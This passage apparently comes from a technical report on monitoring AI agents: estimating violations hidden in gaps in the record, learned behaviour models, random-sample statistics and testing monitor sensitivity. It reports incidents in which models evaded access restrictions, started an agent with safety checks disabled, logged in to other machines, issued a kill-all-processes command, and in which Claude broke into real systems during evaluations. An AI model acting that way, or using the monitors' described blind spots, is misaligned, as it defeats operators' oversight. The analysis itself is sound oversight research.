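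For other rules, a gap causes uncertainty only for a limited time. *Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor that adds up values and starts again from zero at each reset. After a gap, the total is uncertain until the next reset. A monitor can check a daily cap on an agent's payments the same way. If it misses an hour in the morning, it can't confirm that the agent stayed under the cap that day, but it can still prove a violation if the payments it recorded exceed the cap. At midnight the total starts again from zero. The method requires knowing when each gap began and ended.

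An operator can find out in advance which rules tolerate missing events. *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces* (Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, 2017) gives an algorithm that checks whether a monitor can give sound verdicts on a rule when some events are lost, and builds the monitor if it can. Kauffman and colleagues also identify individual verdicts that can be trusted on rules whose verdicts are otherwise unreliable. They conclude that many of the most common rules can be monitored over an unreliable connection.

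These guarantees don't apply to a reviewer, because it has no automaton to track. The operator can at least mark each gap in the text the reviewer reads. Otherwise the reviewer may mistake two actions 20 steps apart for consecutive ones. The operator should also let the reviewer answer "undecided" and count those sessions separately from clean ones.

### Estimating what happened in the gap

An "undecided" verdict can apply to a gap that almost certainly contains no violation or to one that probably does. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to distinguish these cases by using a statistical model of the program to fill in the gap and then calculating the probability that the program followed the rule.

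The model is a hidden Markov model. The program is always in one of several states that the monitor can't see, and each state produces visible events with fixed probabilities. Its parameters are the probability of starting in each state, the probability A(i, j) of moving from state i to state j between events, and the probability B(j, e) that state j produces event e. Standard algorithms can learn them from complete records.

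The forward algorithm, a standard method for such models, goes through the record one event at a time. For each state j, it keeps α(j), the probability that the program has produced the events so far and is now in state j. When the monitor sees event e, the new value is

α′(j) = B(j, e) × Σ α(i) A(i, j)

where the sum covers every state i the program could have come from. States that often produce e gain probability, and states that rarely produce it lose some.

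Stoller and colleagues made two changes. First, they track the state of the rule's automaton, m, along with the hidden state. An observed event moves the automaton from m to a known state n, so

α′(j, n) = B(j, e) × Σ α(i, m) A(i, j)

where the sum now covers only those automaton states m that e moves to n.

Second, they handle unseen events by considering every event that could have occurred:

α′(j, n) = Σ α(i, m) A(i, j) p(j, m, n)

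Here p(j, m, n) is the total probability, in hidden state j, of all events that would move the automaton from m to n. The algorithm repeats this step once for each missing event. If the number of missing events is unknown, the algorithm does the calculation for each possible number and weights each result by that number's probability. Counting events while monitoring is off takes little work and removes this uncertainty.

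At the end, the probability of a violation is the sum of α over the automaton's violation states, divided by the sum of α over all states.

### The Mars rover experiment

The team tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using the rule that every command must eventually succeed without failing first. They generated 200 records averaging 587 events each. About half followed the rule, and in the rest about 30 percent of commands broke it. They then simulated a controller that switches monitoring off to keep overhead under a cap, and it replaced 47 percent of the events with gaps of known length.

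The team chose a model with six hidden states, learned its probabilities from half of the complete records and tested it on the other half. They grouped the test records by the estimated probability that each had followed the rule, then compared each group's average estimate with the share that actually had. The average difference was 2 percentage points. When they checked the remaining events as if nothing were missing, the average difference was 31 points.

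That is a large improvement, but the experiment favoured the method. The records came from a simulator, and the team used the original, complete records to work out which command each gap belonged to, which a real monitor couldn't do. The measure also depends only on whether estimates are right on average, so a monitor that gave every record the same probability, equal to the true overall share of violations, would score perfectly without helping to find them.

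### A two-state example

Suppose an agent is either on task or off task. After each event, an agent that is on task goes off task with probability 0.01, and one that is off task returns with probability 0.05. If the agent is on task when a gap begins, the probability that it is off task after n unseen events is

(0.01 / 0.06) × (1 − 0.94ⁿ)

This gives 4.4 percent after 5 events and 11.8 percent after 20. It levels off at 16.7 percent, the share of time the agent spends off task in the long run, so after a long enough gap, what the monitor recorded beforehand no longer helps predict whether the agent is off task.

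Now suppose the first event after the gap is a request to an unrelated website. Such requests make up 30 percent of an agent's events when it is off task and 2 percent when it is on task. For the shorter gap, the probability that the agent is off task becomes

(0.044 × 0.30) / (0.044 × 0.30 + 0.956 × 0.02) = 41 percent

The figure for the longer gap is 67 percent. If the operator knew only that the agent was on task at the last event before the gap, the agent would have had one more chance to switch, and the two figures would be 45 and 67 percent.

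We can get the probability of a violation by adding a rule to the model. Suppose nobody has approved any deletions, an on-task agent never deletes a file, and 2 percent of an off-task agent's events are deletions.

| | Gap of 5 events | Gap of 20 events |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is off task when the gap ends | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| The same, if the next event is the unrelated request | 41% | 67% |
| The gap hides a deletion | 0.2% | 2.5% |
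| The same, if the next event is the unrelated request | 1.6% | 10% |

A gap four times as long is about 13 times as likely to contain a deletion, because the agent first needs time to go off task. The request after the gap also changes the estimate of what happened during it. The deletion rule alone would give "undecided" in all four cases, but an operator with time to investigate only one gap can use the probabilities to choose which one.

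### Particle filtering

The exact calculation can be slow in ordinary software. In measurements by some of the same researchers, it often added more than ten times as much overhead as monitoring the events themselves. They first calculated the results in advance and stored them in a table, as in *Adaptive Runtime Verification*. This was fast, but the table used a lot of memory and worked only if they knew the possible gap lengths beforehand.

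*Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering* (Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues, 2013) replaces the exact calculation with a set of particles, each a random guess at both the hidden state and the automaton's state. When the monitor sees an event, the algorithm moves each particle to a new state that fits the event and gives more weight to particles that predicted it well. From time to time, it drops particles with low weights and copies those with high ones. During a gap, it draws events for each particle from the model. The estimated probability of a violation is the weighted share of particles in a violating state.

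More particles give a better estimate but take more time and memory. The team tested the method on a small program in which five threads share 100 objects. The rule was that a thread must hold an object's lock when it uses the object's protected data. With a five-state model, 150 particles took up 3.4 kilobytes, compared with 361 for the table and 0.5 for the exact method. The filter was roughly twice as fast as the exact method when it used about half as many particles as would have made their running times equal.

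| Average error in the estimated probability that the lock is held | Exact | Table | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event missing after each observed event | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Two events missing after each observed event | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Two events missing, with a quick check after each gap | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Random guesses surprisingly beat the exact calculation, even though all three methods used the model that had generated the records. The error measure probably explains this. The true answer at each moment is 0 or 1, and the measure tends to give a lower error to estimates near 0 or 1 than to correct probabilities in between. If the lock is held 70 percent of the time, a monitor that always answers 1 has an average error of 0.30, while one that correctly answers 0.7 has an average error of 0.42. The results are therefore better evidence of savings in time and memory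 than of greater accuracy.

The team also measured accuracy on whether the lock was held instead of whether the program had broken the rule, because the estimated probability of a violation was almost always close to zero. Particle filters are poor at estimating the probability of such rare events. In the two-state example, there is a 0.2 percent chance that the shorter gap hides a deletion. About three times in four, none of 150 particles would contain a deletion, and the filter would estimate the probability as zero.

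The time saved hardly matters for agents. With two hidden states and the three states of the deletion automaton, the exact method needs a few dozen multiplications for each missing event, which is negligible next to running a language model. The quick check after each gap, which Kalajdzic and colleagues call a peek, is more useful. The monitor reads one part of the program's current state, in this case the lock, and rules out every guess that doesn't fit. This cut the error by more than half for all three methods. After a gap in an agent's record, the monitor could similarly check whether the customer's file still exists or whether the account balance has changed.

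### Learning a model of an agent

State estimation needs a model of how the agent normally behaves, and an agent's behaviour can change with every new model, prompt or tool. Suppose an update raises the probability of going off task from 0.01 to 0.03 per event. After a gap of 20 events, the agent has a 30 percent chance of being off task, but a monitor still using the old 0.01 would calculate 12 percent.

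Stoller and colleagues argue that a fairly inaccurate model is good enough to fill in gaps. The example partly supports this, because observed events correct some of the model's error. If the next event is the unrelated request, the correct estimate is 87 percent and the outdated model gives 67 percent. But these corrections require informative events, and an operator who reviews only a small share of events sees few of them. During a long gap, the estimate comes almost entirely from the model.

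Researchers have begun to fit such models to agents' behavior, mainly to predict failures. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, describes an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no conditions chosen by experts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves from one state to another in 30 recorded runs of each task and builds a Markov chain from the counts. As the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and steps in if that probability falls below a threshold.

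They tested the system on a simulated household agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Runs with an unsafe outcome | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent if the probability of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe outcomes, but mostly by stopping the agent before it could finish anything. Warning the agent worked much better because it could then change its plan and continue.

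The team also tried the method on self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 30 percent, the method raised no false alarms, but one warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation. At 50 percent it raised false alarms in 75 percent of the safe drives, and at 70 percent in all of them.

Thirty runs are too few for reliable probabilities. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee would take between 185 and 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and the strength of the guarantee. The estimates are least reliable for rare moves. The method adds one to the count of every move that the experts consider possible, so that it doesn't treat unseen moves as impossible. If the agent has visited a state 30 times and has four possible next states, a move it has never made gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3 percent, though the true figure might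 be one in 10,000. The team also says that the model doesn't update while the agent runs, and that it assumes the agent's next move depends only on its current state, which may be false if the chosen conditions leave something out.

### How well the models transfer

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, do not need expert conditions. They reduce each event to a label, such as the name of the tool the agent called, and treat the latest label as the agent's state. On 12 public sets of agent sessions, this method produced automata with only 7 to 43 states.

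They then trained classifiers to predict from these states whether a session would fail. They measured each classifier by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed session a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The best result was 0.94, on customer-service tasks for a telephone company. On the one benchmark with safety labels, it was 0.89. Across five sets of sessions, their method averaged 0.82, while their reimplementation of ProbGuard, which left out the expert-written conditions, averaged 0.64. This suggests that much of ProbGuard's strength comes from those conditions.

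The results on transfer are mixed. On three sets of customer-service tasks, a single automaton built from the sessions of four language models fitted all four perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of an agent's actions more than the language model does. But because the automaton was built from all four models' sessions, the test doesn't show how well it would fit a new model's. Failure prediction transferred less well, with the average score falling from 0.88 to 0.79 when the classifier was trained on a different model's sessions. An automaton built from one set of tasks could follow at most 51 percent of a typical session from another set. An operator would therefore need to rebuild the automaton when the tools or tasks change, and at least recheck the predictions when the model changes.

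In one test, they deleted a single event from each of a number of sessions and checked whether the automaton rejected the result. It rejected between 61 and 98 percent of the altered sessions, depending on the tasks, so it missed up to 39 percent of them. Deletions were generally harder to detect than insertions or swaps. An operator can't rely on a model to detect gaps, so the recording software has to mark them.

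Labels also leave out most of what matters in some violations. Emailing a customer a receipt and emailing a stranger the whole customer file may produce the same label. Even the labels are hard to predict. For one coding agent, the next label was about as uncertain as a coin toss when the previous label was known.

Other researchers are trying different models. *ATLAS* (2026) learns Markov chains whose states are inferred from an agent's actions and observations, which is closer to the hidden states that Stoller and colleagues used. *PrefixGuard* (2026) uses records labelled only with the final outcome to learn to warn of failure partway through a session. Outside language models, *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that learned Markov monitors were more accurate and cautious than alternatives, especially those with no model of the system. These methods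 all predict what comes next, and ProbGuard, for example, observes every step to do so. The same models could in principle fill in gaps, but good predictions from complete records don't show that they would fill gaps well.

### Keeping a full record instead

For most agents, the operator can more simply record every event and go back to the unexamined part if it matters. State estimation comes from settings such as Java programs and rovers, where recording everything is impractical. Much of the overhead there lies in capturing each event, so an event that the monitor skips is lost. The software around an agent already handles every tool call and can store it with little overhead, but the budget doesn't allow a reviewer to read them all. Most gaps in agent monitoring are therefore events that the operator has stored but not examined.

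Rule checks need no gaps. Cho and colleagues' automata take at most 0.015 milliseconds to replay a session, so a computer could run one over all 100,000 of the example deployment's daily sessions in under two seconds. A reviewer needs more compute to fill a gap, but the budget can still cover this in a single case. The earlier session of 40 actions, with 1,000 tokens each, used as much compute as reading 158,000 fresh tokens, including the agent's writing and its rereading of cached history. A reviewer that uses 40 percent as much compute per token could read a gap of 20 actions for the equivalent of 8,000 tokens, or about 5 percent of the session's compute. This would replace an estimated 10 percent chance of a hidden deletion with a direct reading of what the agent did, although the reviewer could still misjudge it.

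*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) similarly divides the work between checks on structured records and a language model that interprets the agent's behaviour. The aim is to keep the audit accurate while using fewer tokens.

Sampling whole sessions also avoids many gaps. Stoller and colleagues mention the same approach in QVM, which they say gives definite verdicts on the objects it follows and none on the rest. For an agent operator, one session that a reviewer has read in full and one that nobody has opened are easier to interpret than two sessions with half their events missing.

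Later review can't stop an action that has already happened. A large backlog also takes far too much compute to read closely, as OpenAI's search of its own records showed, so something has to raise suspicion first, such as a complaint, a failed rule check or an odd event after a gap. The operator also has to keep the records long enough, in a place where the agent can't change them.

Even a "full" record can be incomplete. Leucker and colleagues list buffer overflows and network errors among the common causes of gaps, and Joshi and colleagues add failures of the logging system itself. The record may also show only a single tool call when an agent starts a script that changes hundreds of files. *Runtime Verification of Traces Under Recording Uncertainty* deals with another problem, recorders that capture what happened but not exactly when. If two systems log times only to the minute, and one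 records an approval at 12:05 and the other a deletion at 12:05, the operator can't tell which came first. Numbering all events in a single sequence as they arrive solves this if they pass through the same software.

State estimation is most useful to an agent operator when the full record is unavailable or too large to read. If a contract allows the operator to keep the names of tool calls but not their contents, a model of normal sequences may be the only way to infer what an agent was doing. If thousands of stored sessions contain unread stretches, even a rough model can help the operator decide which to read first. An outdated model is less dangerous in that role, because a bad estimate changes the reading order instead of leading the operator to clear a session that nobody has read.

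## Checking what the monitors miss

The example deployment has ten violations a day by assumption, but a real operator doesn't know the true number. It knows only how many its monitors found, and that count falls when agents behave better or when the monitors get worse. To tell the two apart, the operator has to estimate how many violations it missed. The best evidence comes from the sessions it reviewed at random.

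### Weighting each find

If a session had a 5 percent chance of review and turned out to contain a violation, there were probably about 19 similar ones in sessions that nobody reviewed. The operator can therefore count each confirmed find as one divided by its chance of review, π, and add up the results:

estimated violations = 1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + … + 1/πₙ

The operator can estimate the total number of violations with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which counts each violation found in a random sample as 1 divided by its probability of being selected for review, then adds up the counts. To correct for violations that the reviewer read but didn't recognise, the operator also divides each count by the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the share of violations they recognise among those they read.

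In the layered example, the reviewer reads every session the probe flags and a random 5 percent of the rest. A typical 30 days, with 3 million sessions, would look like this:

| Sessions | Confirmed finds | Chance of review | Weighted total | Corrected for a sensitivity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the probe | 216 | 100% | 216 | 270 |
| Not flagged, picked at random | 1 | 5% | 20 | 25 |
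| All | 217 | | 236 | 295 |

The true number of violations is 300. An operator who ignored the weights would divide the 217 violations found by the 292,500 reviews, apply that rate to all 3 million sessions and get about 2,200. That is more than seven times the true number, because most of the violations found were in sessions the probe had picked out as suspicious.

The estimate of 295 is also partly due to luck. Random reviews find an average of 1.2 violations a month, but in 30 percent of months they would find none, and the estimate would be 270. In 12 percent of months they would find three or more, and the estimate would be at least 345.

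Each weight has to reflect the chance of selection that actually applied. If an overloaded system dropped half its random reviews at busy times, a violation found in those hours counts for 40 sessions instead of 20. The software should therefore store the actual sampling rate with each review. A violation discovered through a customer's complaint has no known chance of selection, so the operator should fix the problem but leave the violation out of the sum.

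### False alarms in the random sample

If nobody checks the flags, the operator can still estimate the share of sessions with a violation, p, from the share that the reviewer flags, q:

p = (q − u) / (s − u)

Here s is the reviewer's sensitivity and u is its false positive rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. If s is 80 percent, u is 1 percent, and the reviewer flags 3 percent of random sessions, the corrected estimate is that about 2.5 percent contain a violation.

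The correction is useless for rare violations. In 30 days, the 142,500 random reviews produce about 1,425 false alarms, and chance alone can move that number up or down by 74. After the correction and weighting, 74 extra flags add almost 1,900 violations to the estimate, when the unflagged sessions contain only 30. A small error in u can distort the estimate even more. If the true false positive rate is 1.1 percent and the operator uses 1 percent, the estimate will include about 3,600 violations a month that never happened.

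Someone has to check the flags carefully, because each mistake in the random group counts 20 times. If an investigating agent wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false alarms, it adds 71 false finds a month, or more than 1,400 after weighting. Staff would need about 12 hours a day to check all 47 daily false alarms from the random reviews, but only about 40 minutes to check just the flags the agent confirms. If the agent also wrongly clears a tenth of the real violations, though, the sensitivity in the formula has to be lowered from 0.8 to 0.72.

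### What a clean sample rules out

The random reviews often find nothing. If a share p of sessions contains a violation and the reviewer never misses one, the chance of n clean reviews in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So when n random reviews find no violations, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

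In one day, the operator reviews 4,750 of the 95,000 unflagged sessions. If it finds no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/4,750, or 0.063 percent, which is about 60 violations among the 95,000 sessions. Dividing by the review's sensitivity of 0.8 raises this to 75. After 30 days and 142,500 reviewed sessions with no violations found, the bound falls to about 2.5 violations a day.

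At 2.5 a day, the limit for 30 days is again 75 violations. In general, a clean sample is consistent with up to about 3/(rs) violations over the period it covers, where r is the sampling rate. Sampling for more days lowers the daily average but not the total, and all 75 could have happened in one afternoon. The average is also of little use if an update changed the agents' behaviour halfway through the month.

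The next table shows what random review can establish at different rates. The last column uses the exact formula, which gives slightly lower numbers than the rule of three.

| Sessions reviewed at random | Overhead | Chance of catching at least one of 1,000 violations | Chance of catching a single violation | Violations still possible after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.8% | 372 |
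| 5% | 0.5% | over 99.9% | 4% | 73 |
| 20% | 2% | over 99.9% | 16% | 17 |
| 100% | 10% | over 99.9% | 80% | 1 |

An operator that can use a tenth of a percent of its compute for random checks will almost certainly learn of a fault that causes 1,000 violations, but it can't show that there were fewer than a few hundred. If even one violation matters, such as an agent copying a customer database to an outside server, no random sample within the budget gives much reassurance. The operator has to prevent such violations through permissions or check for them in every session.

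If 30 days of random reviews turn up one violation instead of none, the upper limit on violations rises from 2.5 to about 4 a day, but the operator also has an example to investigate.

Reports of clean results often leave out the numbers needed for this calculation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that got around restrictions on its access. OpenAI paused its use, added new safeguards and then restored limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of those safeguards, but the post doesn't give the number of sessions. If monitors with a sensitivity of 80 percent had read 3,000 sessions, for example, finding no serious cases would still be compatible with a rate of one in every 800 sessions.

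### How many test cases sensitivity needs

All these corrections depend on s, which the operator also has to measure. A monitor that catches 8 of 10 known violations has a measured sensitivity of 80 percent, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 44 to 97 percent. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71 to 87 percent. The rule of three applies here too, so a monitor that catches all of 60 test cases may still miss up to 5 percent of violations like them.

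If the monitor never recognises a kind of violation, s is zero and 3/(rs) has no upper limit, so a clean sample is no evidence that none occurred. An operator should therefore test each important kind separately. Testing ten kinds with 60 cases each requires 600 cases, and one pass by the reviewer uses 60 units of compute. Finding or writing realistic cases takes far more effort than running them.

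Such cases can come from past incidents, simulations or a closer look at live traffic. OpenAI's October 2026 account of its internal monitoring includes all three, along with red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system.

### Replaying recorded incidents

In the simplest replay, the operator runs a monitor over the stored record of a known violation and checks whether the monitor raises an alarm. The operator can repeat this after every change to the monitor. But if the monitor can pause an agent or ask the user a question, a stored record can't show what would have happened next, so the operator has to run the agent again in a copy of the original environment.

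Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI reran it with the new safeguards in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. In one, the model started a second coding agent with its safety checks switched off, although it didn't need to. In another, it logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. In a third, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill.

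The third case is hard to call minor. No safeguard stopped the command, which did no harm only because it happened to time out before it ran. An operator that grades misses by the damage they caused will underestimate how much harm the next one could do.

OpenAI also cautions that a rerun may not repeat the original behaviour, because models act partly at random and the copied environment is imperfect. Sensitivity is therefore calculated only from the reruns in which the agent misbehaves. If an operator reruns ten incidents, the agent misbehaves in six and the monitor flags five of those, the sensitivity is five out of six, or about 83 percent. Counting the four harmless reruns as misses would give 50 percent, and counting them as successes would give 90 percent.

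A deeper limit of replays is that they can only include incidents somebody has already discovered. If the old monitor found most of the cases in the collection, a new monitor of the same type will probably do well on them. OpenAI's test has a related weakness because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed. The result is good evidence that those problems are now less likely to go unnoticed, but much weaker evidence about new problems.

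Reports from staff or customers provide a partly independent check on the monitors. If people report 20 violations in a month and the monitors had already flagged 15 of them, the monitors' overall sensitivity is about 75 percent. This works only if people and monitors notice violations independently. People mostly report obvious problems, which are also easier for monitors to find, so the method tends to overestimate sensitivity. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, but for the same reason this is fairly weak evidence of high sensitivity.

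### Planting simulated incidents

An operator can stage violations instead of waiting for real ones. For example, it might give an agent a task in a test environment with an invented customer database, arrange for the agent to mail the data out, and mix the session with live ones before they reach the monitor. Because the operator knows which sessions it staged, it can count how many of them the monitor misses. It can also produce 100 examples of a violation that has never happened in live use. The operator has to label the staged sessions so that it can exclude them from its estimates of real violations, and it has to keep the labels where the monitors can't read them.

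Planting sessions in the live stream tests the rest of the monitoring system as well as the reviewer. If 80 of 100 planted leaks should raise an alarm and staff receive only 50 alarms, the other 30 may have been lost in a queue or in a part of the system that was never connected to the monitor.

The weakness of testing monitors with planted violations is that the violations may be unrealistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses two problems with fixed tests, which are that the results may not carry over to real use (external validity) and that a model may recognise a test (evaluation awareness). It also explains the limits of adversarial auditing and of monitoring during training and deployment. For a monitor, the usual danger is that planted violations are too obvious. Someone who writes a fake leak tends to make it look like a leak, whereas a real agent may attach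 the wrong file to a routine email.

People can also only plant violations they have thought of. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the long-running model's failures, which were new to the company.

Test sets also contain far more violations than real traffic does, which distorts some measures and not others. Sheahan compared models as judges of ChatGPT conversations, using a test set in which problem cases were deliberately over-represented. More capable judges did better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1, and their severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, came closer to those of human experts. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are real) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

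F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The ranking is useful to an operator choosing a reviewer, but the scores don't transfer to live traffic. The example deployment's reviewer has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. On a test set where half the sessions contain violations, its precision is 99 percent and its F1 score is 0.88, but these fall to 0.8 percent and 0.02 on live traffic, where one session in 10,000 contains a violation. Operators should therefore ask for sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, since neither depends on how common violations are.

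### Auditing live traffic with a stronger monitor

An audit uses a monitor with more compute to recheck some of the real sessions that the usual monitors cleared. It needs no invented cases and can find kinds of violation that nobody expected. But missed violations are rare, so the choice of sessions matters a great deal.

Suppose the operator uses 100 units a day, or 0.1 percent overhead, to have an investigating agent reread 100 cleared sessions, and that the agent recognises every violation it reads. If it picks from sessions that neither the probe nor the reviewer flagged, it will find about one missed violation every two and a half years. It will find far more among sessions that the probe flagged and the reviewer then cleared. There are about 4,900 of these a day, containing 1.8 violations, so the audit will find one about every 27 days.

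A single missed violation found in a month of such audits gives a rough estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity. The agent has read 3,000 of about 148,000 cleared sessions, so one find suggests about 49 missed violations in total. The reviewer caught 216, so its estimated sensitivity is 216/(216 + 49), or 82 percent. But a single find is consistent with anything from 1 to about 275 misses, or a sensitivity between 44 and 99 percent. The operator would need about a year of audits for a reasonably precise figure, and will probably have replaced the reviewer by then.

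Better selection helps only if the signal is strong. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. Doubling a rate of one in 10,000 gives one in 5,000, so an auditor would still read thousands of harmless sessions for each violation found.

An audit can't reveal mistakes that the auditor shares with the reviewer, so some audits need people, or a monitor of another type.

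### Anthropic's search for a fourth incident

Anthropic's review of about 141,000 past evaluation runs, published in July 2026, found three incidents of unauthorised access but missed a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The July scan never included that run. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a whole set of them. Staff found the set in August while putting together transcripts to share with METR. A more sensitive reviewer would not have found the fourth incident, and a figure of 100 percent coverage of the 141,000 runs would have been correct but would not have revealed that any were missing.

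Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of agents working for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

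Finding the known incidents again is a sensible replay test built into the search, but four cases are very few. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 20. The four were also so alike that they are closer to one test case than to four. All happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, where Claude had been told it was in a simulation but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

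The first stage also left about 472 million transcripts for which Claude's review provides no evidence. Finding no incidents in a random sample of 3,000 of them would only establish that fewer than about 472,000 contained one. Anthropic's conclusion rests on the argument that an agent can't break into an outside system without leaving a network or web address in the transcript. This argument is plausible for this kind of incident and much stronger evidence than any sample Anthropic could feasibly have checked, but it depends on the transcripts being complete.

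### Would the methods detect a higher risk?

An outside evaluator has asked a similar question about Anthropic's monitoring as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates as low the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which roughly means acting on aims that a reasonable person would object to. The report bases this rating on the product of three quantities for each kind of misalignment: the probability that it exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nothing would prevent. Monitoring mainly affects the third. If an operator believes that its monitors prevent 90 percent of the harm and they really prevent 50 percent, the true risk is five times the estimate.

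In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

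A hypothetical example shows why the second criticism matters so much. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and the company's checks would come back clean 95 percent of the time if the risk were low. If the checks would detect a high risk 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 1 percent. If they would detect it only 20 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 8.6 percent, so the company has learned almost nothing from passing.

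Anthropic relies partly on the argument that its monitoring would detect a model behaving badly. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because Anthropic didn't notice that its evaluations had an open internet connection, or that Claude had broken into real systems, until events at OpenAI prompted a review. Mowshowitz is also sceptical that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that monitors would catch it at least once. Repetition doesn't help if the monitor can't recognise the plan. Mowshowitz still accepts the low risk rating for current models.

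METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so Jurkovic and colleagues did not test the monitors themselves. Outsiders can't check the withheld examples. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing, and that its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not alter their conclusions. They expect different terms for future work, after Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

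Anthropic already concedes some of the same points in its report. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. Anthropic and METR disagree mostly about how much confidence is still justified given these limitations. METR has the stronger argument on monitoring, because a company that wants credit for a clean record has to show how often its monitors would have caught misbehaviour.

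### Figures to ask an operator for

Someone judging a monitoring programme from outside can learn a lot from five figures, provided each comes with the details that give it meaning.

| Figure | Details to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of sessions and of actions that each monitor examines, and which agents the total leaves out | "100 percent" refers only to the probe, or only to systems already connected to the monitor |
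| Sensitivity | The number and kinds of test cases, where they came from, and the date | One average with no number of cases, or a test that predates the current model or tools |
| Random-check rate | The share of unflagged sessions reviewed at random, the number of reviews and the number of confirmed finds | No random checks, or "no violations found" without the number of reviews |
| Delay | The time from the violation to a person's response, including the slowest 1 percent of cases | An average, or a clock that starts when the monitor raises a flag |
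| Overhead | Monitoring compute as a share of which agents' compute | A total that stays flat while the agents' work doubles |

Coverage is the easiest of these to overstate. Anthropic's risk report describes a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. A coverage percentage calculated from the monitoring system's own logs would have left those agents out of both the numerator and the denominator.

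Several failures show up only when figures are compared. If overhead is steady but sessions are getting longer, the reviewer must be reading fewer of them or less of each. If the monitors keep catching 80 percent of planted cases while audits turn up more and more missed violations, the planted cases no longer resemble the real ones. And if the reported delay improves during a surge in activity, the system may be dropping reviews instead of queuing them.

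The number of violations found can fall because a monitor has become less sensitive, even if the agents behave no better. Suppose a new tool cuts the example probe's sensitivity from 90 to 45 percent, while agents still commit ten violations a day. The reviewer then finds 108 violations a month in flagged sessions, down from 216, but the average number found in the random sample rises from 1.2 to 6.6 a month. Weighting both groups and correcting for the reviewer's sensitivity gives 135 violations in flagged sessions and 165 in the rest, for the same total of 300.
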